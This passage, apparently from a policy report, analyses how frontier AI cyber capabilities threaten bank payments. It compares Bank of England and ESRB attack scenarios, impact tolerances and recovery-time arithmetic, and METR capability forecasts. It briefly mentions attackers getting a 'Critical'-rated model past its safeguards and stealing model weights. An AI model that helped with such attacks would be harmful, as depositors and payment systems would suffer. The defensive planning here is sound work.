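The NCSC's November findings also support the opposite view. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already obtain. Best practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly said the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will probably not change what attackers want but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The trade body UK Finance concluded from the Bank's July report that the risks are old but firms have less time to manage them. On this view, a bank would do better to fix its basic security than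 to write a more severe scenario.

That is sound advice about where to spend money, but prevention mainly affects how often attacks succeed, and has less effect on how long payments will be down after one does. The argument also depends on good practice being more common than it is. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. Some deficiencies will be minor, so this does not mean that 92% of banks would fall to an attack. But a planner cannot assume that the bank and all its suppliers do everything the NCSC recommends.

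The number of attempts matters too. If it rises tenfold, a bank has to stop nine in ten of the attacks that would previously have succeeded to keep the number of breaches the same. The attacks may also not stay easy to detect, as the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be designed for stealth.

The lack of a surge in exploitation was a stronger argument a few weeks ago. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The Linux kernel project, whose code runs on much of the world's servers, had patched over a thousand flaws in a month. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. Both reports can be true, since attackers with AI can strike more often while still using old weaknesses.

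If most real intrusions start with a forgotten password or an unpatched server, a scenario should start that way too. Managers will find it harder to dismiss than a sophisticated attack through an unknown flaw, and the outage can be just as long.

### Attackers first, defenders later

European authorities expect attackers to benefit first. The ESRB's General Board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. This led to a warning on 25 June, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), an analysis the ECB published in November, argues that attacks are becoming cheaper and faster while protection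 becomes more expensive, as reported in EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Even banks with strong security face risks from unequal access to advanced models.

Attackers also have an easier task because they need only one weakness that the bank has overlooked, while the bank has to find and repair many more, including those in other companies' software.

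The ESRB still expects defenders to gain more in the long run, as it says they did from earlier technological changes. There is good reason to agree, since a software maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers and can use AI to find mistakes before releasing code. But precedent is a weak guide to timing, and the ESRB does not say when defenders might catch up. Other authorities are less sure which side will benefit. The Bank of England says the answer depends on the three variables discussed earlier, and Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, calls the balance uncertain.

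These positions differ less than they seem to, because the European authorities are describing the next few years and none of them expects attackers to keep the advantage forever. A scenario for 2027 should assume that attackers have the advantage. A bank choosing a payments platform to last 15 years has to consider both that attackers might keep it and that defenders might gain it.

Part of the attackers' lead comes from the US export controls described earlier, which could loosen or tighten. Attackers face fewer such barriers than defenders do. Andrew Bailey warned the G20 that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

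### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank's July scenarios all assume that firms will have to patch far more often and far faster, and that this will cause more errors and outages. The scenarios differ in how well defenders cope.

In the best case, large firms, key suppliers and important open-source projects find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use them at scale, and the repair backlog stays roughly stable. Even so, the sector's staff have to patch continuously, some repairs cause outages, and the work draws money away from innovation. Firms may come to rely on a handful of AI developers for their defence. Attacks elsewhere in the economy might leave some companies short of cash and struggling to repay their loans, but the Bank assumes little damage to banks' balance sheets.

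In the middle scenario, AI improves but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on its own. Large firms and major suppliers adapt, but many smaller ones do not. Disruption then reaches the large firms through a provider they share, such as a small software supplier, a company that manages IT for several banks, or a telecoms operator. Attackers might break into the provider, or it might shut down as a precaution. Its customers might also struggle to patch and restore their connected systems at the same time.

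In the worst case, AI's offensive abilities improve rapidly, attackers get them quickly through a leak or open-weight models, and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog of unfixed flaws rises sharply, including in widely used software from outside suppliers. Attackers exploit the same or similar flaws at several firms at once, or firms rush out untested patches to stop them. Suppliers cannot help every customer at once. Disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing (working out what each party to a trade owes) and settlement (the final exchange of money and assets). If nobody can tell how far the damage extends, confidence in the wider system may weaken.

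The Bank's "worst case" is only the worst of these three, and worse cases can be imagined. For example, the ESRB's harshest scenario includes a hostile state choosing the most damaging moment and a campaign of false information to frighten depositors, both of which the Bank's lacks.

### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB begins with attackers and their motives. In *Gradual erosion of trust in non-critical institutions*, criminal groups and some state-linked attackers seek money, so they target smaller banks, crypto-asset firms and other financial companies with weak security and easily moved assets. AI models of limited ability are for sale on the dark web, though it is unclear whether they are genuine frontier models. No EU institution has authorised access to such a model, and there is no coordinated EU response.

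Most banks in this scenario suffer only minor losses, but the authorities have to put one into resolution, the official process for handling a failing bank. Several crypto-asset firms lose large amounts of data, and some of them go bankrupt. Customers of small banks move their savings to large ones. Rating agencies later downgrade smaller banks, which raises their funding costs and leads to more withdrawals. The wider financial system keeps working throughout.

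*Strategic intelligence gathering by banks and authorities* describes spying on banks and authorities, not by them. A few highly capable states have the best models through government contracts, and within three months their intelligence services have hidden footholds in most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice anomalies but generally dismiss them as "system noise". Central banks see more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that nobody has got in. Over the following years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from EU banks, but financial services continue without interruption.

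In *Coordinated disruption of core infrastructure*, a hostile state obtains a fully working frontier model. Western intelligence learns of this but wrongly expects attacks on defence, energy and water. The state instead gains footholds in payment, clearing and settlement systems and prepares a disinformation campaign. When it fears discovery, it attacks early, spreads false information and leaks the model to criminals and activist hackers, who join the attack. Backup arrangements cannot absorb the attack, and the EU financial sector suffers severe short- and long-term damage.

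The ESRB does not say how likely any of these is. It also warns against treating them as separate, ascending levels, since they can overlap. A state that had spent years spying inside a bank would already have some of the footholds it needed to disrupt the bank.

### Comparing the six

| Scenario | Attackers | Attackers' AI | Defenders' AI | Duration | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: defenders ahead | Unspecified | Spreads slowly | Keeps backlog stable | Ongoing | Strain and some outages |
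| Bank: shared providers | Unspecified | Better, but unreliable against strong defences | Works well at large firms, unevenly elsewhere | Unspecified | Several firms disrupted together |
| Bank: rising backlog | Unspecified | Improves fast and spreads fast | Firms adapt too slowly | Unspecified | Higher risk of a system-wide event |
| ESRB: erosion of trust | Criminals, some linked to states | Limited models from illegal sellers | No authorised access | Into the medium term | Money leaves smaller institutions |
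| ESRB: espionage | Highly capable states | Best models | Authorities have no access | Three months to get in, then long-term | Services run, but secrets and business are lost |
| ESRB: coordinated attack | A state, then criminals and activists | Full model, later leaked | No comparable model | Unspecified | Severe damage across the sector |

The Bank's scenarios vary the technology and the defence but don't describe the attackers. The ESRB describes the attackers in detail, but its defenders are always short of good AI. In the Bank's shared-provider scenario, a bank has access to a better model, uses it well and still loses service. A bank that used only the ESRB's scenarios might miss this possibility and conclude that such access would solve its problem.

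For most firms, the shared-provider scenario is the best starting point for a severe but plausible test. It requires no further leap in AI, and faulty updates and power failures at a single supplier have already disrupted many customers. The rising-backlog scenario would be a reasonable next step up in severity. It has partly come true among open-source maintainers, whose backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities reported by Anthropic roughly tripled between May and November.

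The coordinated attack is harder to judge. Its attackers have to stay hidden in several well-guarded systems until they are ready, and there is little evidence that AI models can do this. States might manage it by combining skilled people with AI. A small bank would gain little from testing this scenario because it could do nothing about most of the events, but central banks and payment system operators are responsible for handling this situation.

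If severity is measured by the length of an outage, the espionage scenario has a severity of zero, even though it leaves foreign intelligence services inside most of the EU's large banks. A bank that wants to test for this scenario needs another measure, such as how long an intruder stays undetected or how many customer records are stolen.

The ESRB's data end on 1 June, and it assumes that criminals have to buy models of doubtful quality from illegal sellers. That assumption is out of date, because by November criminals could legally download an open-weight model comparable to the best closed models of June. A planner who reuses the erosion-of-trust scenario should give the criminals better tools and add banks with average security to the targets.

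### What the published scenarios leave out

None of the six specifies how many firms lose service, for how many hours, or how many payments are missed. That is reasonable in a document meant to start a discussion, but a bank cannot test its plans against "significant disruption" until someone supplies those numbers.

The sizes matter because, as the Bank remarks, suppliers may be unable to help everyone at once. Suppose a supplier with 12 bank customers takes two days to repair its own systems and can then reconnect four banks a day. The first four are back at the end of the third day and the last four at the end of the fifth. A bank that planned for a two-day outage because the supplier promised a two-day repair could be three days short. It would need to ask the supplier where it stands in the queue, and it would not have known to ask from a description in words alone.

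Both authorities also leave out when the events in their scenarios begin and how much warning firms get, although the ESRB mentions three months for the spies to establish themselves.

More surprisingly, the scenarios also omit the failure of the defenders' own AI supplier. The Bank's best case lists dependence on a few AI developers as a risk, but those developers keep operating. In the ESRB's scenarios, defenders lack good access to AI from the start, rather than losing it partway through an incident. Anthropic has already suspended access to its models, so such a loss can happen.

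A bank that loses an AI tool can end up with less repair capacity than it had before adopting it. For example, AI might let a bank raise its repairs from 220 to 400 a month, and the bank might then move a third of its engineers to other work. If the developer withdrew the model, the remaining engineers could make only about 147 repairs a month. Other banks using the same model would lose capacity in the same week, so it would be difficult to borrow engineers from them. A planner could add the model's withdrawal to any of the six scenarios with one sentence.

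The ESRB's three scenarios also omit outages caused by patches, although the ESRB warns in its paper that frequent, rapid patching makes such outages more likely. Each scenario begins with an attacker instead. A bank that relied on these scenarios alone would never practise undoing a bad update while under attack.

Firms should not expect the authorities to supply all these numbers. Business Quarter reports that the Bank, the PRA and the FCA are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance on managing cyber risk that explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new rules. The Bank will have to set numbers for the frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test, but those will suit the firms taking part. A smaller bank can set its own by starting from the worst outage that any comparable firm has suffered and making one thing worse at a time. It could double the length of the outage,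 then assume that the main supplier's other customers are also down, then take away its own AI tools. This would show the bank where its plan stops working, which is more useful than knowing whether the plan survived one scenario that someone else chose.

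## Tolerance thresholds: how much disruption is too much

A bank that makes its scenarios steadily harsher will find the point where its recovery plan fails, and must then decide whether the plan is good enough. A plan that fails only after a month without power may be fine, but one that leaves customers unable to buy food for a week is not. UK regulators call the dividing line an impact tolerance. They introduced the idea in a 2018 discussion paper, according to *Impact Tolerances* (2021), a guide for fund managers by the Investment Association, a trade body.

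The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires firms to set an impact tolerance, the "maximum tolerable level of disruption", for every important business service. Firms must state it as a length of time, adding other metrics where relevant. An important business service is one that a firm provides to people outside it and whose disruption could threaten the firm itself, an insurer's policyholders or, in some cases, the UK's financial stability. Making customers' payments would usually qualify, but staff payroll does not because it is internal. A firm must still include payroll in its tests if an important service depends on it.

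### Finding the limit

The PRA suggests that a firm imagine an outage, judge the damage, and consider longer outages until the damage becomes serious. The tolerance has to be shorter than the outage that causes serious damage. For example, a bank might conclude that after six hours without payments most customers are only annoyed, and after 24 hours some have missed a bill but the bank can refund the late fee. After 60 hours, some have gone without medicine, which a refund can't make up for. The bank might then set its tolerance at 48 hours.

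The limit on disruption has to hold at peak times as well as on ordinary days. If a disruption would leave customers short of money sooner around payday, the bank has to use the shorter payday limit all month.

The FCA's threshold is the point of "intolerable harm" to customers, meaning harm from which they cannot easily recover. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), written for insurers, has a separate category for inconvenience, where the customer loses no money and the firm has put things right, even if the customer is still unhappy. It suggests combining such categories with the percentage of customers affected. Because the PRA is concerned with the firm and the financial system, a bank regulated by both needs a tolerance for each, though it may set them at the same point.

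A time limit alone can be misleading when a service is only partly down, because a bank processing 5% of its normal payments could claim that the service is running. The PRA therefore suggests adding a measure of volume or value where appropriate, such as a rule that payments must not stay below 80% of normal capacity for more than 24 hours.

### Other limits that look similar

Banks already have several limits with similar names. The examples in this table are invented.

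| Measure | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact tolerance | Disruption to users of a service | Payments down for at most 48 hours |
| Risk appetite | Risk the bank will take to meet its aims | At most one serious outage in five years |
| Recovery time objective | Time to restore a system | Login system back in 8 hours |
| Recovery point objective | Recent data the bank can afford to lose | At most 15 minutes of payments |
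| Loss-absorbing capital | Financial losses the bank can survive | £420 million |

Risk appetite involves likelihood, whereas an impact tolerance assumes that the outage has already begun. The subtitle of the Investment Association's guide, "Appetite for disruption", confuses the two.

Recovery objectives are the engineering targets that keep a service within its tolerance. After an attack, the bank in the table might need 5 hours to work out what happened, 8 to rebuild its login system, 20 to restore payment records and 12 to check them. If it has to do these jobs one after another, payments are back after 45 hours, just inside the limit. If the login system takes 12 hours instead of 8, the total is 49 hours and the bank breaches its tolerance. Engineers who look only at their own system's target could easily miss the breach.

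A recovery point objective limits lost data rather than downtime. If a bank processes 200 payments a minute, an objective of 15 minutes means it accepts having to reconstruct up to 3,000 payments.

Capital can help with the financial consequences of an outage, but it cannot restore the service. The ESRB's *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2023) suggests that authorities could lower banks' capital requirements during a severe incident so that banks still running could lend more. The ESRB concedes that authorities can do little if the incident has also stopped the financial infrastructure and their own systems.

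### How the rules differ

UK firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, according to *UK authorities issue reporting and regulatory updates for banks*, by Moody's. The test is harder for market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses. Their scenarios must be "extreme" but plausible, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational Resilience*.

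The Basel Committee's 2021 principles for operational resilience use the term "tolerance for disruption". The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is legally binding but covers only technology-related disruption. The ECB sets a fixed recovery time for market infrastructures.

| Regime | Who sets the limit | Disruption covered | Form of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
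| UK rules for banks and insurers | The firm | Any cause | A time, plus other measures where useful |
| DORA | The firm | Technology | An impact tolerance, with recovery time and recovery point objectives |
| Basel principles | The bank | Any operational risk | Left to the bank |
| ECB expectations for market infrastructures | The authority | Cyber incidents | Recovery within two hours |

The Basel Committee defines tolerance for disruption as the disruption a bank is "willing to accept" given a range of severe but plausible scenarios. Under this definition, a bank facing better attackers could decide to accept longer outages. The UK rules give banks less room to do this because they base the limit on when the harm becomes serious. Under them, if AI makes a 60-hour outage more plausible, a bank with a 48-hour tolerance has to recover faster.

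The ECB's two-hour limit is the easiest to enforce and compare. It suits a handful of similar institutions whose failure would stop everyone else from operating. A single limit would make less sense if it had to cover both a large bank's payments and a small insurer's claims department, so the other regimes let firms choose their own. But a firm can then choose a limit it already knows it can meet, and supervisors have to challenge it.

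### Limits for the whole system

In March 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, set a tolerance for disruption to critical payments after a cyber incident. It said the system should be able to make these payments by the end of the value date, the day they are due.

The FPC's limit is a deadline, so the time available depends on when a disruption starts. If a bank's systems fail at noon, it has at most 12 hours to make that day's critical payments. A bank could restore service within its own 48-hour tolerance and still miss the FPC's deadline. The FPC therefore wants firms whose failure could threaten UK financial stability to consider its limit when they set their own tolerances.

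The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test showed that meeting the deadline could be harmful or impossible. According to the Bank's *FPC summary and record March 2023* (2023), paying on time may mean paying the wrong people if an attacker has corrupted the data, and a bank may be unable to restore its service until a failed supplier or payment system recovers.

The FPC had recognised in 2021 that recovering by the deadline could be harmful, but in March 2023 it said much more about what firms should do in that case. It kept the deadline and still expected firms to be able to meet it in severe but plausible scenarios. Where meeting it would be harmful or impossible, the FPC expected firms to have planned, tested and paid for other ways to limit the damage, such as extending credit to customers whose money has not arrived. The damage includes financial losses spreading to other firms, disruption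 spreading to other services, and a loss of confidence that interrupts vital services. The FPC also extended the tolerance to operational disruption from any cause.

The revised rule is better than one with no exceptions, which would have pushed banks to send payments they had good reason to think were wrong. But it could give banks an excuse to miss the deadline, and it is harder to supervise because someone has to judge whether a bank's emergency credit limited the harm.

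The ESRB proposed a similar idea for the EU, the systemic impact tolerance objective. It marks the point at which authorities judge that the financial system can no longer absorb a disruption and the incident becomes systemic. Authorities would set one for each key economic function, such as payments, and use it mainly to judge whether their own crisis response is fast enough.

Authorities would also set lower thresholds, so that they could act before disruption reached the systemic limit. In an invented example for card payments, they might alert one another when 10% of payments have failed for two hours, start emergency measures at 25% for six hours, and set the systemic limit at 40% for a day. The gaps between thresholds matter because damage can accelerate once firms and customers start reacting to one another.

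The 2023 paper proposed no such numbers. The ESRB recommended simple, conservative measures that reflect both severity and duration, with regular reviews, and admitted that setting them would involve "educated guesswork". No cyber incident had yet become systemic, so the authorities had nothing to calibrate the measures against.

### Why a limit helps when the threat is unknown

A bank customer who can't pay for medicine for three days suffers the same harm whether the cause is a criminal using an AI model, a bad patch or a fire. The PRA tells firms to assume disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability when setting a tolerance. A bank can therefore set its tolerance now, without knowing when the next capability shock will come or how large it will be.

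Let *h*(*t*) be the harm to users after *t* hours without the service, and *H* the most harm the bank will accept. The tolerance *T* is the longest outage for which

*h*(*t*) ≤ *H*

The attacker's ability does not appear in this formula, but it affects the recovery time, *R*, which the bank compares with *T* in a test. If a better attacker reaches the backups and *R* rises from 45 hours to 60, the tolerance stays at 48 hours and the bank has to cut 12 hours from its recovery time. Its engineers can work on that without agreeing on how likely an attack is.

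The uncertainty returns when the bank tests itself, because someone has to decide how far the attacker gets and therefore how large *R* could be. A tolerance does not determine how severe the scenario should be, but it is still useful because it fixes one number in the comparison. Without it, a bank that did badly in a test could decide afterwards that a 60-hour outage was acceptable.

The PRA says rapid technological change may be a reason a firm cannot stay within its tolerance, because improvements take time. This allowance might excuse a bank for a while after a sudden gain in AI capability, but it does not raise the limit. The PRA still expects a firm that falls short to have a plan, with dates, for fixing the problem.

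A more serious objection is that the formula's only variable is the length of a single outage at a single bank, while the harm to users also depends on other things.

### Many short outages

If a bank with a 48-hour tolerance has five ten-hour outages in one month, its customers lose 50 hours of service. The bank still complies with the UK rules as written, because the PRA says a tolerance should cover a single disruption and should not consider frequency.

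Short outages are common. In 2025, nine large UK banks and building societies told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they had had 158 IT failures over roughly two years. These failures lasted at least 803 hours in total, an average of about five hours each. Easier attacks and hurried patches could make such outages more frequent.

Whether five ten-hour outages are as bad as one 50-hour outage depends on the harm. A market trader who takes only cards loses 50 hours of sales either way. Someone with a week's food in the cupboard can get through the five short outages without much trouble, but might not have managed the long one in a worse week. The bank therefore needs a cumulative limit as well as a limit on a single outage.

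The Monetary Authority of Singapore limits total unscheduled downtime for each of a bank's critical systems to four hours in any 12 months. The example bank would have exceeded a limit that strict during its first outage. It would have exceeded a looser limit of 24 hours in any 30 days four hours into the third outage, in time for managers to act before the fourth and fifth. The period should be any 30 days rather than a calendar month, because a monthly count would reset to zero on the first.

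The PRA presumably left out frequency because nobody can predict it. But a cumulative limit needs no prediction, because it counts outages that have already happened. It does need a rule for planned maintenance. Counting planned downtime gives a bank a reason to put off security patches that require a restart, while excluding it lets the bank label almost anything as planned. One answer is to exclude maintenance that the bank announced several days ahead, up to a fixed number of hours.

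### Fast recovery of bad data

An intruder spends six days quietly changing the account numbers to which a bank sends payments, then shuts the system down. The bank restores the previous night's backup in 20 hours, within its 48-hour tolerance, and loses less than a day of data. But the backup contains the intruder's changes, so the bank starts sending customers' money to criminals.

The last clean backup is a week old. To use it, the bank would have to rebuild a week of genuine transactions, which might take 60 hours. That would breach its tolerance, even though restoring the backup is the right decision. The PRA says that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it when a firm cannot be sure of its data, and that a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate actions.

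Tolerance thresholds should include an integrity condition, so that an outage counts as over only when the service is both running and correct. DORA similarly requires firms to make checks and reconciliations when they recover from an incident. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a Dubai Financial Services Authority research paper that is not official policy, uses the term "trusted recovery" and also covers completing unfinished work and reconciling the results.

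A bank needs to define "correct" as a maximum error rate, because it might never reopen if it insisted on perfection. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would misdirect 300 payments a day at a bank that handles 3 million. The bank might accept 300 errors of £20 that it can refund, but not 300 errors in payments for houses. It could set separate limits for large and small payments, then resume the small ones first.

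A slow bank could also use an integrity condition to justify staying closed. To prevent that, the bank can add a deadline for helping customers while it checks the data. For example, it might have to offer emergency credit within 24 hours, whatever the state of its records. This follows the FPC's 2023 approach, and it requires the bank to have a way to identify customers and lend to them without the system it is repairing.

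### Several banks down at once

Bank A has a million customers, and 400,000 of them also have an account at Bank B. If A fails alone for 40 hours, 600,000 people have no way to pay. If B is down for the same 40 hours, none of A's customers can pay. A's outage then harms two-thirds more people although nothing at A has changed, and both banks are still within their 48-hour tolerances.

Outages can also follow one another. If Bank A is down on Monday and Tuesday and Bank B on Wednesday and Thursday, a shop that serves both banks' customers has four days of disruption, though again neither bank breaches its tolerance.

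Vermeulen, Sydow and colleagues (2025) argue that cyber stress tests need a system-wide view because the effects of an incident spread through confidence and finance as well as operations. The PRA expects a bank to consider what happens if several of its own related services fail together. A bank could extend this to failures at its competitors by setting a shorter tolerance, say 24 hours, for times when other large banks are down. It would have to build the capacity for faster recovery before an incident.

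A system-wide limit could be used to identify excessive disruption even when every bank is within its own limit. Suppose authorities decided that no more than 30% of the country's payments should be disrupted for longer than a day. Three banks handling 10%, 15% and 20% of payments could each fail alone without breaching that limit, but if all three failed together, 45% of payments would be disrupted. No bank would have broken its own limit, so it is unclear who would be at fault. The ESRB's proposal partly addresses this by treating the system-wide limit as a test of the authorities.

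Authorities could ask the largest banks to recover sooner, or arrange a common backup. The Bank of England raised both possibilities in July, when it asked whether the present recovery standard was still adequate for systems that support the most critical services, and mentioned a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service. In 2024 the ESRB also suggested weighing the pros and cons of system-wide backup arrangements. A shared backup could reduce the harm when many banks fail together, but those banks would all depend on it, and it would be an attractive target.

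### Switching off on purpose

If a bank disconnects its payments system because it suspects an intrusion, it has caused an outage, and those hours should count towards its tolerance. But counting them can push managers to keep the system running when it should be disconnected.

Suppose a precautionary shutdown would last 50 hours. If the bank stays connected, there is a 30% chance that the intruder will cause a ten-day outage. A manager who cares only about the 48-hour tolerance will stay connected, because shutting down is certain to breach it and staying connected has a 70% chance of avoiding a breach. Yet staying connected has a longer expected outage, 72 hours (30% of 240) compared with 50.

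A breach of two hours and one of eight days count as the same failure under a threshold, so the bank should also report how far it exceeded the limit. Excluding precautionary shutdowns from the count would stop the threshold from discouraging them, but a bank could then shut down whenever it liked and leave customers without service. It is better to count the hours and judge the decision to shut down separately, based on what the managers knew at the time. The bank should also agree beforehand who can order a shutdown and on what evidence, so that staff don't have to argue about it during an incident.

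Shutdowns by suppliers are harder because the bank doesn't make the decision. A software company that disconnects 12 banks to protect itself may be acting sensibly, even if all 12 breach their tolerances. The PRA expects firms to stay within their tolerances whether or not they use outside suppliers, while the FPC accepts that restoring a service before the supplier recovers may sometimes be impossible. The two positions are compatible if the bank has prepared another way to provide at least part of the service. Before an incident, a bank should therefore find out what would lead its supplier to disconnect it and what evidence the supplier would need before reconnecting.

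### AI developers' thresholds

AI developers also set thresholds, but for what their models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserved its highest cyber rating, "Critical", for models that could, without human help, either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place during development as well as at release.

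OpenAI has given this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute considers their success on the Zero Energy range to be evidence for it. The rating is important information about the tools attackers might have, but it does not mean that any bank's payments will be down for more than 48 hours.

For that to happen, an attacker would have to get a model of this kind past its safeguards, choose the bank, break in and reach something that payments depend on. The damage would also have to take more than 48 hours to repair. Several of these steps depend on the bank. If it can rebuild from protected backups in 30 hours, it could stay within its tolerance even after a successful attack by a "Critical" model. A bank that needs 60 hours would breach its limit after the same attack, or after a power failure unrelated to AI.

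A bank can still be at risk from a model with a lower rating, because an ordinary criminal with a stolen password and a weaker model can cause a long outage if the bank has no clean backups. OpenAI's threshold describes one model under test conditions, and OpenAI could not set it to reflect the different defences of thousands of organisations.

The rating affects what a bank should test. A model that can attack well-protected systems makes it more plausible that an intruder will reach the backups, which could double the recovery time. When a developer announces such a model, the bank should rerun its recovery test assuming an intruder has reached the backups. It has no reason to change the tolerance, because the new model doesn't change how long customers can go without payments.

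## Unknown timing: planning without an arrival date

A bank that reruns its recovery test when a developer announces a dangerous model is relying on the announcement to come early enough. It may, because attackers often have to wait months to get a new capability. But the developer had the model before announcing it, a thief might have had it by then too, and the damage could take months to show. A single date for "the arrival of the capability" in a plan could therefore mean when the developer first had the model, when it was announced, when attackers got it, or when the damage appeared.

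### Four dates

| Date | What happens | What a bank can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A developer has a model with the capability | Very little |
| Release | Customers get access, sometimes only selected ones | The day itself |
| Attacker access | Someone hostile can use the capability | New open-weight models, but rarely a theft |
| Harm | Services fail or attackers get inside | Outages at once, hidden intrusions late |

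The laboratory date is the hardest to learn. In October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with far more access than outsiders usually get. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the evidence could help other developers. Even the people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A bank with no access is unlikely to know what the next model can do before its developer announces it.

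Release dates are public, but finding out what a model can do takes longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one model typically takes at least one or two weeks, and that METR skips some models. In May, METR still had no figure for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had just broken AISI's cyber trend.

Attackers don't all gain access to a new AI capability at the same time. A state that steals a model's weights could have the capability long before a criminal who waits for an open-weight equivalent. The bank can see when developers publish an open-weight model, but it may never hear about the theft.

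Harm can also stay hidden. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the NCSC's account of the autumn's AI-driven incidents, some of which stopped services while others gave attackers "a foothold for further agent-driven activity". A foothold gained in October might not cause an outage until March.

The dates do not always come in this order. If someone steals a model before its release, attackers have it before customers do. Harm from an older capability can also rise while a newer one is still restricted. The NCSC dates the marked rise in attacks from September, but Moonshot AI did not publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November, so the earliest attackers cannot have been running their own copies of it. A rise in attacks therefore does not show when attackers obtained any particular model.

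A scenario should state when a developer first has a model, when it releases the model, when attackers get an equivalent, and when the first bank loses service. These dates might be January, March, August and September. A bank that starts work at the March release would have five months before attackers can use the capability, while waiting for the first outage would leave it no time to prepare.

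### Forecasts that were too slow

In March 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) estimated that it has doubled faster since 2024, every 89 days on a new set of tasks or every 109 days on the earlier set. The models were the same, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by almost a fifth.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that the leading models can finish tasks that would take a person roughly a working week.

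Forecasts for cyber tasks also underestimated the pace of progress. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and models released that spring then beat both trends. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months over its full record since 2019, much longer than its figure for recent years.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 12 months |
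|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 (cyber) | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| METR, March 2025 (software) | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 (cyber) | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, November 2026 (software) | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the Astra models' success on Zero Energy surprised AISI too. The result confirms that progress has stayed fast but doesn't show how fast, because nobody can calculate a doubling time from a network that a model defeats on every run.

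Individual forecasters have had the same trouble. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (at a 50% success rate), with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. At the time, the leading model's horizon was about five hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November, the leading models had horizons of about a working week, near the top of Cotra's range, though METR had changed its tasks since the forecast.

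These forecasts all underestimated progress because the forecasters were fitting trends while progress was accelerating. The same method would overshoot if progress slowed, so a planner shouldn't assume that the next forecast will also be too low. Planners could reasonably use the latest doubling time as the main case and a shorter one as a variant.

### What a trend can support

The doubling time is the most dependable part of this record. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

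That is good enough for planning a programme. By the end of a bank's nine-month security programme, the horizon would be almost four times as long at AISI's rate and 5.7 times as long at METR's latest rate. The bank should therefore design the programme for the attackers it will face at the end, and expect to revise it along the way.

A trend is much less useful for predicting when models will reach a particular level. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest rate. A forecast that models will reach some level in June could therefore be about four months too early or too late, even if growth is steady.

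There are other reasons to distrust the exact horizons. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November tasks are longer, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates too.

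The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. It is therefore much easier for a model's time horizon to rise from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's cyber horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, within that flat range. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern as METR's, the uneven scale could explain part of the jump after that model.

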